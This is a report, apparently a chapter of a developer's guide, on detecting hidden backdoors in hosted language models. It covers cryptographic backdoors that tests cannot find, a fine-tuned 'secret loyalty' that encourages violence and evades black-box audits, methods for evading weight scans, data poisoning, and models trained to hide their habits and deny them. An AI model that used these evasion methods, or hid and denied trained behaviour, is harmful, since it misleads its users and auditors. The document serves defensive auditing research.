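The rule also depends on three conditions that are easy to break. The tests have to be independent, so ten rewordings of one letter don't count as ten tests. They have to resemble real traffic, and whoever judges the replies has to notice the failures. If the judge catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

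These tests don't help much against a trigger that an adversary has chosen. If the trigger is a four-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>16</sup> possibilities. A tester who sent a billion prompts of 1,000 random words each would try about 10<sup>12</sup> of them, and would have a one in 10,000 chance of hitting the trigger. At $1 per million tokens, the prompts would cost at least a million dollars.

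The 3/*n* rule still holds here. After three million test letters without a failure, the developer can be confident that the assistant fails on fewer than one in a million *ordinary* letters, and this may well be true of a backdoored model. But the attacker sends a letter that contains the trigger. The failure rate on such letters could be close to 100%, and the tests don't measure it because none of the three million letters contained the trigger.

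### A backdoor that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a sufficiently careful adversary can hide behaviour from a tester who sees only inputs and outputs, even if the tester chooses inputs cleverly instead of sampling them at random.

In one example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a classifier that decides whether to approve loans. The bank checks the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate. But the firm has built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and it sells this service to applicants.

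In the formal definition, honest training produces a classifier *h*. The dishonest firm produces a different one, *h̃*, together with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can take any input and change it slightly so that *h̃* gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if, for every efficient test procedure *A*,

$$\left|\Pr\left[A^{h} = 1\right] - \Pr\left[A^{\tilde h} = 1\right]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

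Here the test *A* can query the classifier on any inputs, and it returns 1 to report a backdoor. "Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than some power of *n*, the security parameter, which is roughly the length of the secret key. The term negl(*n*) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any power of *n*. So an efficient test reports a backdoor almost exactly as often for the honest classifier as for the dishonest one.

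The construction uses digital signatures, the same tool that would let a provider prove that a router hadn't altered its answers. The firm keeps a private signing key and builds the matching public key into the classifier, along with a routine that checks signatures. The classifier treats part of every input as a possible signature on the rest:

$$\tilde h(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's choice} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature} \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

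The two classifiers give the same answer to every input that doesn't contain a valid signature, so a test procedure can tell them apart only by sending an input that does. Producing such an input without the private key means forging a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, any efficient procedure has only a negligible probability of doing this, and therefore of finding an input on which the classifiers differ.

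Guessing doesn't help either. A random guess at a 128-bit code has a 1 in 2<sup>128</sup> chance of being right, so a tester who made a billion guesses a second for the age of the universe would have roughly a one in a trillion chance of success.

The theorem assumes that secure signature schemes exist, which is true if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. A developer who rejects the theorem's assumption would also have to stop trusting the signatures that protect software updates.

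Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that seeing the backdoor at work doesn't help an observer use it on a new input. If an attacker had sent the complaints assistant a signed letter, a developer who had logged it could resend it and get the same wrong refund. But the developer couldn't write a different letter that triggered the backdoor, and so couldn't find out what else the attacker could do.

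Their results concern classifiers, which return one of two answers or a single number. Extending them to language models seems fairly easy, since the construction treats the original model as a black box and only adds a check in front of it. A provider could add that check to its server software without changing the model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models and also covers cases in which the tester can read the weights.

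The theorem applies to an adversary who controls how the model is built and wants to deceive its users. It is not evidence that any model on the market has a backdoor. Someone who plants text on the web can't install a signature checker and has to rely on the model learning the right association from examples, which it may not do. Associations learned that way are less exact than a signature check. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, variants of the ordinary-looking trigger that the model had never seen in training worked just as well as the original. This makes the trigger easier for an attacker to use, but also easier for a tester to find, because more inputs set it off.

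A developer can also defend against a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers, which cancels the effect of any change smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger change. A developer could try something similar with text by having another model reword each letter before the assistant reads it. This would remove a signature but not a trigger that depended on the letter's subject.

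### A model with a secret loyalty

The theorem describes the worst case. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026), Lamerton and Roger hid a behaviour by ordinary fine-tuning and then looked for it with existing audit methods. They trained Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favour one politician. When a user showed extreme views, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even violently, if doing so would benefit this politician. In all other conversations, it was meant to behave like a normal assistant.

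The training set had about 60,000 artificial conversations. Many were examples where the model should not show the hidden behaviour, because the user held different views or the politician was someone else. At all three model sizes, the behaviour appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that met the condition. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't meet the condition, and in at most 1% of those about other politicians. On ordinary chats, the trained models' word probabilities were almost the same as the original models'.

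Lamerton and Roger then tried five standard techniques, each with ten prompts that they ran three times. In one, they asked the model about its loyalties. In others, they wrote the start of the model's reply or of its private notes and let it continue, or had it write both sides of the conversation. They repeated the tests with different amounts of inside knowledge. The table shows the best result from any technique.

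| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also that they can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Also the condition that sets this one off | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 10% | 17% | 13% |

The third row is the most surprising, because those auditors knew what sort of conversation brought out the behaviour and still couldn't elicit it. Each zero comes from only 30 replies, so by the 3/*n* rule the true success rate could be as high as about 10%. But every cell is zero for every technique, which is strong evidence that these methods rarely work without the politician's name.

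Petri, an automated auditor in which one model holds long conversations with another to look for problem behaviour, did no better at first. It couldn't reliably tell the trained models from untrained ones until it was given both the politician and the condition. It then brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations. However, the smallest untrained model also produced replies that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations, so an auditor without a clean copy for comparison could easily have flagged a model with no hidden loyalty. Comparing politicians works better. When Lamerton and Roger ran the five techniques on the 7-billion model using all the facts about the behaviour, they got it 18% of the time for the right politician and 4% to 8% for four others.

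An auditor could in principle run this comparison for every plausible pair of politician and condition. With 100 politicians, 100 conditions and 20 conversations per pair, that would take 200,000 conversations, and it would work only if the right pair was among those tested.

The models were small by current standards, and the scenario was narrow and rather crude. A loyalty that led a model to describe one company's products slightly more warmly would do less damage per conversation but might be even harder to notice. The behaviour also appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own tests, which suggests the audits failed partly because the loyalty was fragile. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with better data could make it more robust.

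A less careful attacker would have been easier to catch. When the researchers left out the examples of when not to act, the model misbehaved in 22% of similar conversations that should not have set it off, and in 19% of those about other politicians. For comparison, they trained a plain backdoor with a fixed phrase and a fixed response. The model learned it from fewer than 1,000 examples, but it gave the planted response to as many as 21% of inputs without the phrase until more training cut that rate to 1%. Hastily planted backdoors may therefore activate without their triggers.

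### Searching the training data instead

Lamerton and Roger had more success when they looked at the training data. They diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, drew 100 at random from each mixture and had another model rate how worrying each was, from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at about 3% it was one of three. The models trained on these mixtures still showed the loyalty 56% to 65% of the time, but the static audits found it in at most 3.3% of replies, even when the auditor knew which politician was involved.

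This is a real success, because a single genuine hit is enough to start an investigation. But the counts are tiny, and the poisoned share was very large by the standards of web poisoning. In each mixture, two of the roughly 90 harmless conversations also got the top rating, a false alarm rate of about 2%. Souly and colleagues' largest training set would hold about 260 million documents if each had 1,000 tokens. At the same false alarm rate, a monitor would flag more than five million harmless documents along with the 250 poisoned ones. Lamerton and Roger also warn that an attacker could write training examples that each look innocent on their own. A developer who rents a hosted model can't use the method, because only the companies that trained the model have the data.

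### What the tester has to know

Russinovich's experiments produced backdoors that a tester could detect from a model's outputs only by knowing the trigger. He trained six models with between 4 and 120 billion weights to ignore any text that carried a certain marking, which served as the trigger. The models left the marked text out of summaries and answered questions as if it weren't there. One variant, used to review code, stopped reporting security flaws that he had planted. Someone who knew the marking could expose the backdoor with a few questions. In one check, the original model recovered all eight facts hidden in marked text, and the backdoored version recovered none.

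This backdoor also makes the 3/*n* rule hard to apply, because a reviewer that withholds problems gives the same output as one that found none. To count such failures, a tester has to plant known flaws that carry the marking and check whether the model reports them.

A tester who knows roughly what form the trigger takes can try to guess it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and tried to recover their triggers. The simplest method worked best. They added each of about 24,000 candidate strings to about 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often the bad behaviour followed. This found the trigger in every model whose backdoor worked well. But the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, and they already knew which behaviour to look for and where in the prompt the trigger belonged.

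The search takes about 3.6 million requests per model, which a well-funded auditor could afford, but it doesn't scale to longer triggers. If the trigger were any pair of strings from the same list, there would be 576 million pairs to try, requiring about 86 billion requests. Hughes and colleagues concluded that no method they tried reliably finds every backdoor. They noticed that backdoored models often became easier to jailbreak, meaning that many kinds of prompts could get them to ignore their safety rules. A model that is unusually easy to jailbreak might therefore be worth examining further, although many models without backdoors are easy to jailbreak too.

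*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, August 2026) reports more hopeful results from a method that needs no knowledge of the trigger. The tester sends an ordinary message, such as a request for a joke, then sends the model's reply back as the next message, up to ten times. The replies tend to drift towards the model's fine-tuning data, which may set off a backdoor if the data included one. The method caught five of six backdoored models with between 3 and 15 billion weights. It set off a backdoor in 23 of 120 chains of messages, while repeating the same message ten times did so for only one of the 120 combinations of message and model.

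The test was easy because 80% of the fine-tuning examples were malicious, so the text didn't have to drift far. The backdoors also had explicit labels, which a real attacker would avoid. Two of the five detections each relied on one successful chain out of 20. If that is the true rate for those models, a repeat of the whole test would miss each of them about 36% of the time. For one of the two, the clean version of the same model produced two false alarms, so the evidence for that detection is very weak. I would be surprised if the method found a few hundred poisoned documents in a frontier model's pretraining data. But it looks worth running on a small fine-tuned model from an unknown source, since it takes only a few hundred requests.

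### What ordinary testing does find

Most faults in a product occur without a trigger, and testing is good at finding them. If the assistant makes a certain mistake in 10% of replies, testers who read its replies to 29 randomly chosen letters have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. They need 299 letters if the mistake occurs in 1% of replies, and about 3,000 if it occurs in 0.1%. They don't need to know in advance what the mistake will be, as long as they can recognise it.

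Tests can also find some behaviours that were deliberately trained into a model. *AuditBench* (2026) describes tests on models that researchers had trained to have hidden habits and to deny them. The models rarely disclosed these habits, but some, such as flattery and self-promotion, were visible in ordinary replies. Automated auditors identified the habit about 51% of the time on average in the easiest group of models and 22% in the hardest. The most successful tools worked from text alone and did better than those that could look inside the model. A habit that affects many conversations is easier to notice than one set off by a narrow trigger, because an auditor has more chances to see it.

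A developer is also more likely to find hidden behaviour if it tests with real material. Hu and colleagues' more effective trigger was text that might appear in the files or requests of one particular target. Outside auditors would probably never enter this text, but the targeted firm would as soon as it tested the agent on its own work. With the 4-billion-parameter model, a few dozen attempts would very likely have produced the attacker's command. The firm would notice it only by checking the agent's commands as well as whether the agent finished the task.

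## Would access to the weights and training data settle the question?

Access to the weights and training data would let an inspector find many hidden faults that a developer's tests miss, but it couldn't prove that none remain. It helps most against outsiders who poison the data, and least against a dishonest provider. Most developers couldn't use this access themselves, so they depend on inspectors the provider has let in and on what the law or a contract requires the provider to disclose.

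### The case for looking inside

Casper and colleagues argue that questioning a model can reveal failures but can't rule them out. The results depend on the tester's guesses about where problems lie, and a developer who knows the questions can fix the answers without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because its explanations often don't match how it reached the answer. The paper then describes what further access would add.

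Gradients make the search for bad prompts much faster. A gradient measures how much a small change in each input number would change the result. Suppose a tester is looking for a prompt that makes the complaints assistant promise a refund, and tries replacing single tokens in a 20-token prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 2 million possible replacements. Someone with the weights can estimate the effect of all of them from one forward and one backward pass through the model:

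$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})\cdot\nabla_{e} L$$

Here *e*<sub>old</sub> and *e*<sub>new</sub> are the lists of numbers that represent the old and new tokens, and *L* measures how far the model is from giving the bad answer. The estimate is rough, so the tester runs the most promising candidates to check them. The resulting prompts often look like nonsense, and a person would be very unlikely to think of them. Outsiders can get some of this benefit by using another model's gradients. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 used prompts optimised on open-weight models. But another model's gradients don't help find a backdoor that exists only in the closed model.

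A model's activations can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by matching their politics. An auditor could train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell conservative users from liberal ones using the activations alone. If the probe can't tell them apart, the model probably isn't treating the two groups differently. The strength of this evidence depends on the quality of the probe, since the information may be present in a form the probe can't detect.

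Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training and uncover abilities that the training only suppressed. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can therefore find out what it would do for someone who stole it.

An auditor can use development records to decide what to test. For example, if the people who rated a model's answers all came from one social group, the auditor can test for that group's biases, and if the developer's own tests skipped a subject, the auditor can cover it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, and that a model can do damage inside the company long before release. Testing the finished model would be too late to prevent that damage.

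Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have. An answer the auditor collects is proof of what the system produced, while evidence from inside the system is less conclusive. The same test still works after the maker changes the model's design, and it takes few enough resources to repeat constantly. But Cen and Alur accept that black-box access can't reveal a maker's intentions or show whether the maker followed good practice, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the two papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues make a convincing case that more access allows more scrutiny, but full access may still not be enough.

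### What inspectors can find in the weights

Questioning would almost never find a secret trigger phrase, but it can be easy to see in the weights. In November 2026, Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, presented a way to read trigger words from a fine-tuned model without running it. The auditor needs the original base model and about half a dozen harmless fine-tunes of it. For each token *k*, the auditor takes the numbers *x<sub>k</sub>* that represent the token at some layer and multiplies them by Δ*W*, the difference between the suspect's weights and a trusted model's. In simplified form,

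$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\,x_k \rVert, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

The size of the result, *σ*(*k*), shows how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's response to that token (a word or word fragment). Every fine-tune of the same base model changes the response to some tokens a lot, so the auditor subtracts the average among harmless models, *μ*(*k*), and divides by their standard deviation, *s*(*k*), to get a score, *z*. If *σ*(*k*) is 4 in the suspect model, and harmless models average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, *z* is 6. The method reports the token with the highest *z* across all the layers it scans.

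One test model answered questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agreed with whatever answer the user suggested. The scan ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and applied it to 14 ordinary backdoored models of two types, and the scan identified part of the trigger in every one. But the 14 models shared only six trigger designs, and each had about 360 million weights, roughly a thousandth as many as the largest Llama model.

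Khilar then designed attacks to defeat the scan. It examines only the early layers, so an attacker can plant the backdoor in later layers and fill the early ones with harmless-looking changes. The scan found none of the triggers in 16 models built this way. When the changes to the early layers were random noise, the backdoor still worked every time, so evading the scan did not weaken it. Another attack, which penalised the scan's own measurement during training, also evaded detection. In the resulting models, the trigger still ranked first at some individual layer, so a better way of combining layers might find it.

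Scanning may also work less well on large models. Khilar cites earlier detectors of tampered fine-tunes whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. If someone poisoned the pretraining data, there may be no clean base model to compare with. Because the scan looks for individual trigger words, it would probably miss a condition that depends on meaning, like the one in the secret loyalty experiment.

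Another approach is to check for backdoor activity as the model answers. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many slightly altered copies of a model's weights. They record how each alteration affects the model's answers to trusted examples and its answer to a new input. If the model is handling the new input normally, the same alterations tend to disturb both. If a backdoor produced the answer, the effects match less well, because a stealthy backdoor has to use weights that hardly affect normal answers. The method's AUC on language models was at least 0.98, even when the attacker had trained the model so that its activations looked normal.

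This method can't find a trigger in advance, but it could flag the letter with the secret phrase when it arrived, before the assistant paid the refund. False alarms would be a problem. If one letter in a million contains the trigger and the method wrongly flags 1% of ordinary letters, the firm would investigate about 10,000 harmless letters for each real attack.

Looking inside isn't always better than asking, either, as the AuditBench tests on models with hidden habits showed.

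### A backdoor that full access can't reveal

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for certain training methods, a backdoor can be hidden even from an inspector who has the weights and all the training data. They plant it in the random numbers used for training. Their weaker, signature-based backdoor is provably hidden only from someone who can't look inside the model, since an inspector might notice the part that checks signatures.

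It applies to a simple kind of classifier that uses random Fourier features. The classifier multiplies an input *x* by many lists of random numbers *g<sub>i</sub>*, takes a cosine of each result, and adds up the cosines:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Training adjusts only the *w<sub>i</sub>* and leaves the *g<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* as they were drawn. A dishonest trainer draws the *g<sub>i</sub>* so that multiplying any of them by a secret key gives almost exactly a whole number plus a half. Adding the key to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*), every term changes sign and so does the total, which turns a rejected loan application into an approved one.

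The trainer uses the correct data and algorithm but plants a backdoor by rigging the random numbers used in training. To tell these numbers from ordinary random ones, anyone without the secret key would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are too hard for any computer. Publishing the data therefore doesn't expose the backdoor. A mathematical proof that the trainer ran the right program doesn't expose it either, unless the customer supplies the random numbers or can check where they came from.

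The result covers only this method and a similar one, both for networks with a single hidden layer whose first weights stay random. Language models have many layers, and training changes all their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether the backdoor would survive further training. Anyone who sees the same input with and without the key can also recover the key by subtraction and use it on any input, a weakness that the signature version lacks.

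Later work has extended the theory to larger networks. Khilar points out that these results all assume an attacker who constructs the weights, and cites an argument by Kaneko about attackers who can only poison data. In that case the model must learn from examples how to recognise the trigger, so the recognition rule must be learnable, and an inspector with the weights should be able to reconstruct it. If Kaneko is right, access to the weights could in principle expose what a web vandal or dishonest contractor has planted, but it would offer no such assurance against the maker, who also decides what inspectors see.

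Training data is also hard to check because there is so much of it. Someone who read a million documents chosen at random from a set of 260 million would have a 62% chance of encountering at least one of the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for their attack, and would then have to recognise it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judge that methods for auditing data and models are both significantly underdeveloped. They describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users get past the model's safety rules. Anyone could inspect R1's weights, which DeepSeek had published, but the account that Banerjee and Aarne cite was written by Pliny, who had planted the text, and a co-author.

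### Thompson's compiler

Inspecting one layer of a system still leaves the inspector trusting the layers beneath it, as Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns human-readable source code into instructions a machine can run. Thompson described one altered to add a secret password whenever it compiled Unix's login program, and to insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. The attacker could then delete the alterations from the compiler's source code. Anyone who read the source of either program would find nothing wrong, but every new compiler built with the old one would still contain both alterations.

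An inspector who approves a model's weights has checked only part of what determines its behavior, which also depends on the tokenizer, the system prompt, the filters and the chips. Attestation can cover some of these layers, but it requires trust in the chip maker.

Programmers have a partial defence against Thompson's attack. In 2005, David A. Wheeler described how to expose the attack by rebuilding the suspect compiler with an unrelated one and comparing the results. Similarly, an inspector can run the same weights with independent software on different hardware, so an attacker would have to corrupt several unrelated suppliers.

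### Who could inspect a frontier model

Most developers couldn't inspect a frontier model even if a provider gave them one. Running a model with 405 billion weights at 16 bits each requires at least 11 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Fine-tuning all the weights by the usual method takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 6.5 terabytes, which requires at least 81 of these chips. Developers would also need people who know how to interpret the results, and such people are scarce.

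Providers have good reasons to keep weights closed. A thief who copied them would get a model that was very expensive to train, and anyone who had them could fine-tune away the safety training. A provider can also fix a hosted model for every customer at once, as Anthropic did when it added a new classifier to Fable 5, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

These arguments are strong against publishing weights but much weaker against showing them to a few inspectors. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors develop their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one, so that the weights never leave the provider's servers. Auditors could also work on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules could bind them, as they already bind financial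 auditors. Casper and colleagues also suggest that employees may be a bigger leak risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

### Inspectors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both started letting outside evaluators work inside the company in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The team has six researchers, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged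 material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

METR had weaker rights in its earlier reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only Anthropic's internal risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. METR saw much more for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public.

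OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether models try to undermine the company's controls, whether training encourages this, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

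*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request them just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

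| Assessment | What the evaluators can see | What the company can keep out of the published report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, review published 20 October | The internal risk report | Anything, including the whole review |
| METR at Anthropic, review published 5 November | The private risk report and extensive other internal data | Any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, terms announced 15 October | Roughly what an employee on a risk team can see | Only material in preset categories |
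| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, training data, records and researchers | Confidential information, and unconfirmed statements by employees |

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. Mowshowitz argues that the pilot falls short of that pledge, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes it as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz still welcomes the pilot and considers the assessors credible.

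METR's access has already revealed something to the public that testing the models could not. In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR also openly disagreed with Anthropic about the July models. It accepted that catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

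Outsiders can't check the evidence, however. A House of Commons committee asked about the redactions in METR's report on AI research at Anthropic. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company would not share the unredacted report, because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

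Another weakness is that an evaluator that depends on a company for money or continued access has a reason to be lenient with it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

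These assessments are probably the best evidence available to a developer worried about hidden behaviour, but they are incomplete. They focus mainly on whether models work against their makers' intentions, and none of Apollo's stated questions is about data poisoned by an outsider. A developer also can't use them to check whether a router or cloud host is serving the model that the evaluators examined.

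### What the law requires providers to disclose

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to firms that build AI systems on them. The documentation must explain the model's abilities and limits well enough for those firms to meet their legal duties. It must also describe the training data's type, its origin and how the maker selected it. Makers can still protect trade secrets. The Act exempts many open-weight models from this duty, but not the most powerful ones.

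The maker must also publish a summary of its training data, using the European Commission's template. The template covers the main public datasets and the top 10% of web domains by volume of text collected. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, seek access to a model or its source code, and fine the maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A firm that builds on a model can file a complaint if the maker breaks the rules, which helps small developers that can't afford to sue.

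The summary makes it harder to lie about broad categories of data, and it may show a developer that a model was trained on unsuitable sources. It is almost useless for detecting poisoning. An attacker's pages could easily be on one of the unlisted domains, and an entry for Wikipedia doesn't show which articles a vandal had edited when the maker copied them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A company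 can redact its published documents but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the originals for five years.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar duties and a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law gives developers the right to see training data, and a model that approves fraudulent refunds would fall far below their thresholds. The laws help developers indirectly, by giving model makers a legal reason to guard against tampering and by making it safer for employees to report tampering.

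### What a contract can add

A developer can ask the provider to promise more than the law requires. Large customers can often negotiate such terms, while small ones usually have to accept the standard agreement or choose another provider. How useful a promise is depends largely on whether the developer could tell if the provider broke it.

| Promise | How the developer could detect a breach |
|---|---|
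| Serve a named version at a stated precision | Attestation, or log probabilities and a trusted copy. Text alone would often miss a quantised version |
| Give notice before changing the model | Regression tests, if the change is large enough |
| Sign every answer | Automatic checks |
| Delete prompts after a fixed period | A leak, an auditor or a whistleblower |
| Report any poisoning or tampering it discovers | Someone else revealing it |
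| Use training data only from stated sources | An auditor, a regulator or a court case |

The first three promises are worth pursuing because a developer can check them at least partly without an insider's help. The others mainly give the provider a reason to be careful. Even an honest provider can't report a backdoor it hasn't found. A router or cloud host usually can't promise anything about training data, and the developer may have no contract with the company that trained the model.

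A developer can also ask for an independent auditor's report, and should check what access the auditor had. Casper and colleagues consider this information essential for interpreting any audit. A report based only on questioning the model adds little to tests that the developer could run alone.

Compensation rarely covers the whole loss. Standard terms often limit a provider's liability to about what the customer paid over the previous year. Under such a limit, a firm that pays $5,000 a year for its complaints assistant and loses $100,000 to fraudulent refunds would recover at most $5,000, even if it proved that the provider had broken its promises.

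## What changes when the model's output moves a machine?

When a hosted model directs a machine, a bad answer can injure someone before anyone reads it. An answer can also arrive too late to be useful. No practical amount of testing can show that dangerous commands are rare enough. Training the model to refuse harmful requests helps less than it does in a chatbot, because many commands that could hurt someone look harmless as text.

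### From choosing skills to moving joints

The simplest way to connect a language model to a robot is to have engineers program a set of skills, such as going to a named room or picking up an object, and let the model decide which to run and in what order. SayCan, an early system of this kind, also took account of what the robot could physically do. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts. The language model plans, a translation program turns the plan into instructions the robot accepts, the robot carries them out, and its sensors report the result to the model, which plans again.

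Any developer with a suitable robot can now control it with a hosted model. In July 2026, Google released a planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, through its public API. Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the developer lists the functions the model may call, such as navigation, and streams video and speech to it. In their demonstration, the model directed Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, to fetch a snack.

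A model can also write a program for the robot to run, which lets it combine the robot's functions in ways the engineers never considered. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) describes the voice mode of the Go2, a robot dog that Unitree began selling in 2023. The voice mode sent spoken requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which returned code that could combine 24 functions, and the robot ran that code.

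Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, take camera images and an instruction and output movements directly, without a menu or a program. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to RT-2, which treated movements as tokens and so generated them the same way as words. Many newer VLAs output a series of movements from one observation. This makes the motion smoother, but by the end of the series the robot is acting on an old image. OpenVLA, with 7 billion weights, is open-source, so a developer can run it without a remote API.

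General chat models are still bad at controlling a robot's movements directly. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), the best model completed only 5.5% of simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, when it had to direct a robot arm's movements itself. Legged robots are even harder to control because they fall over. Controlling one directly in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but the models managed one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the researchers paused the simulator while waiting for each reply.

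The models did much better when they steered a controller that could already walk or grasp. But on 40 standard kitchen tasks, every language model that supervised a VLA did worse than the VLA alone, partly because the models overrode good movements. They helped only on new tasks that the VLA couldn't do.

| What the model produces | Example | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| A choice of skills | Gemini Robotics ER 2 directing Spot | Google's servers, through an API |
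| Code | The Go2's voice mode in 2024 | OpenAI's servers, through an API |
| Speed and turning commands for a trained walking controller | Claude models steering a Go2 | Their provider's servers, through an API |
| Movements of an arm and gripper | OpenVLA | A computer the developer controls |

In 2026, remote APIs are suited to slow decisions, such as where a robot should go next or whether a task is finished. Fast decisions generally have to be made on or near the robot.

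### What companies are using

The most advanced factory trial so far took place at working Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed. A Gemini Robotics ER model acted as the planner and kept track of the job, while a VLA controlled the arms and hands. Google DeepMind released the VLA to robotics partners on 10 November, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable.

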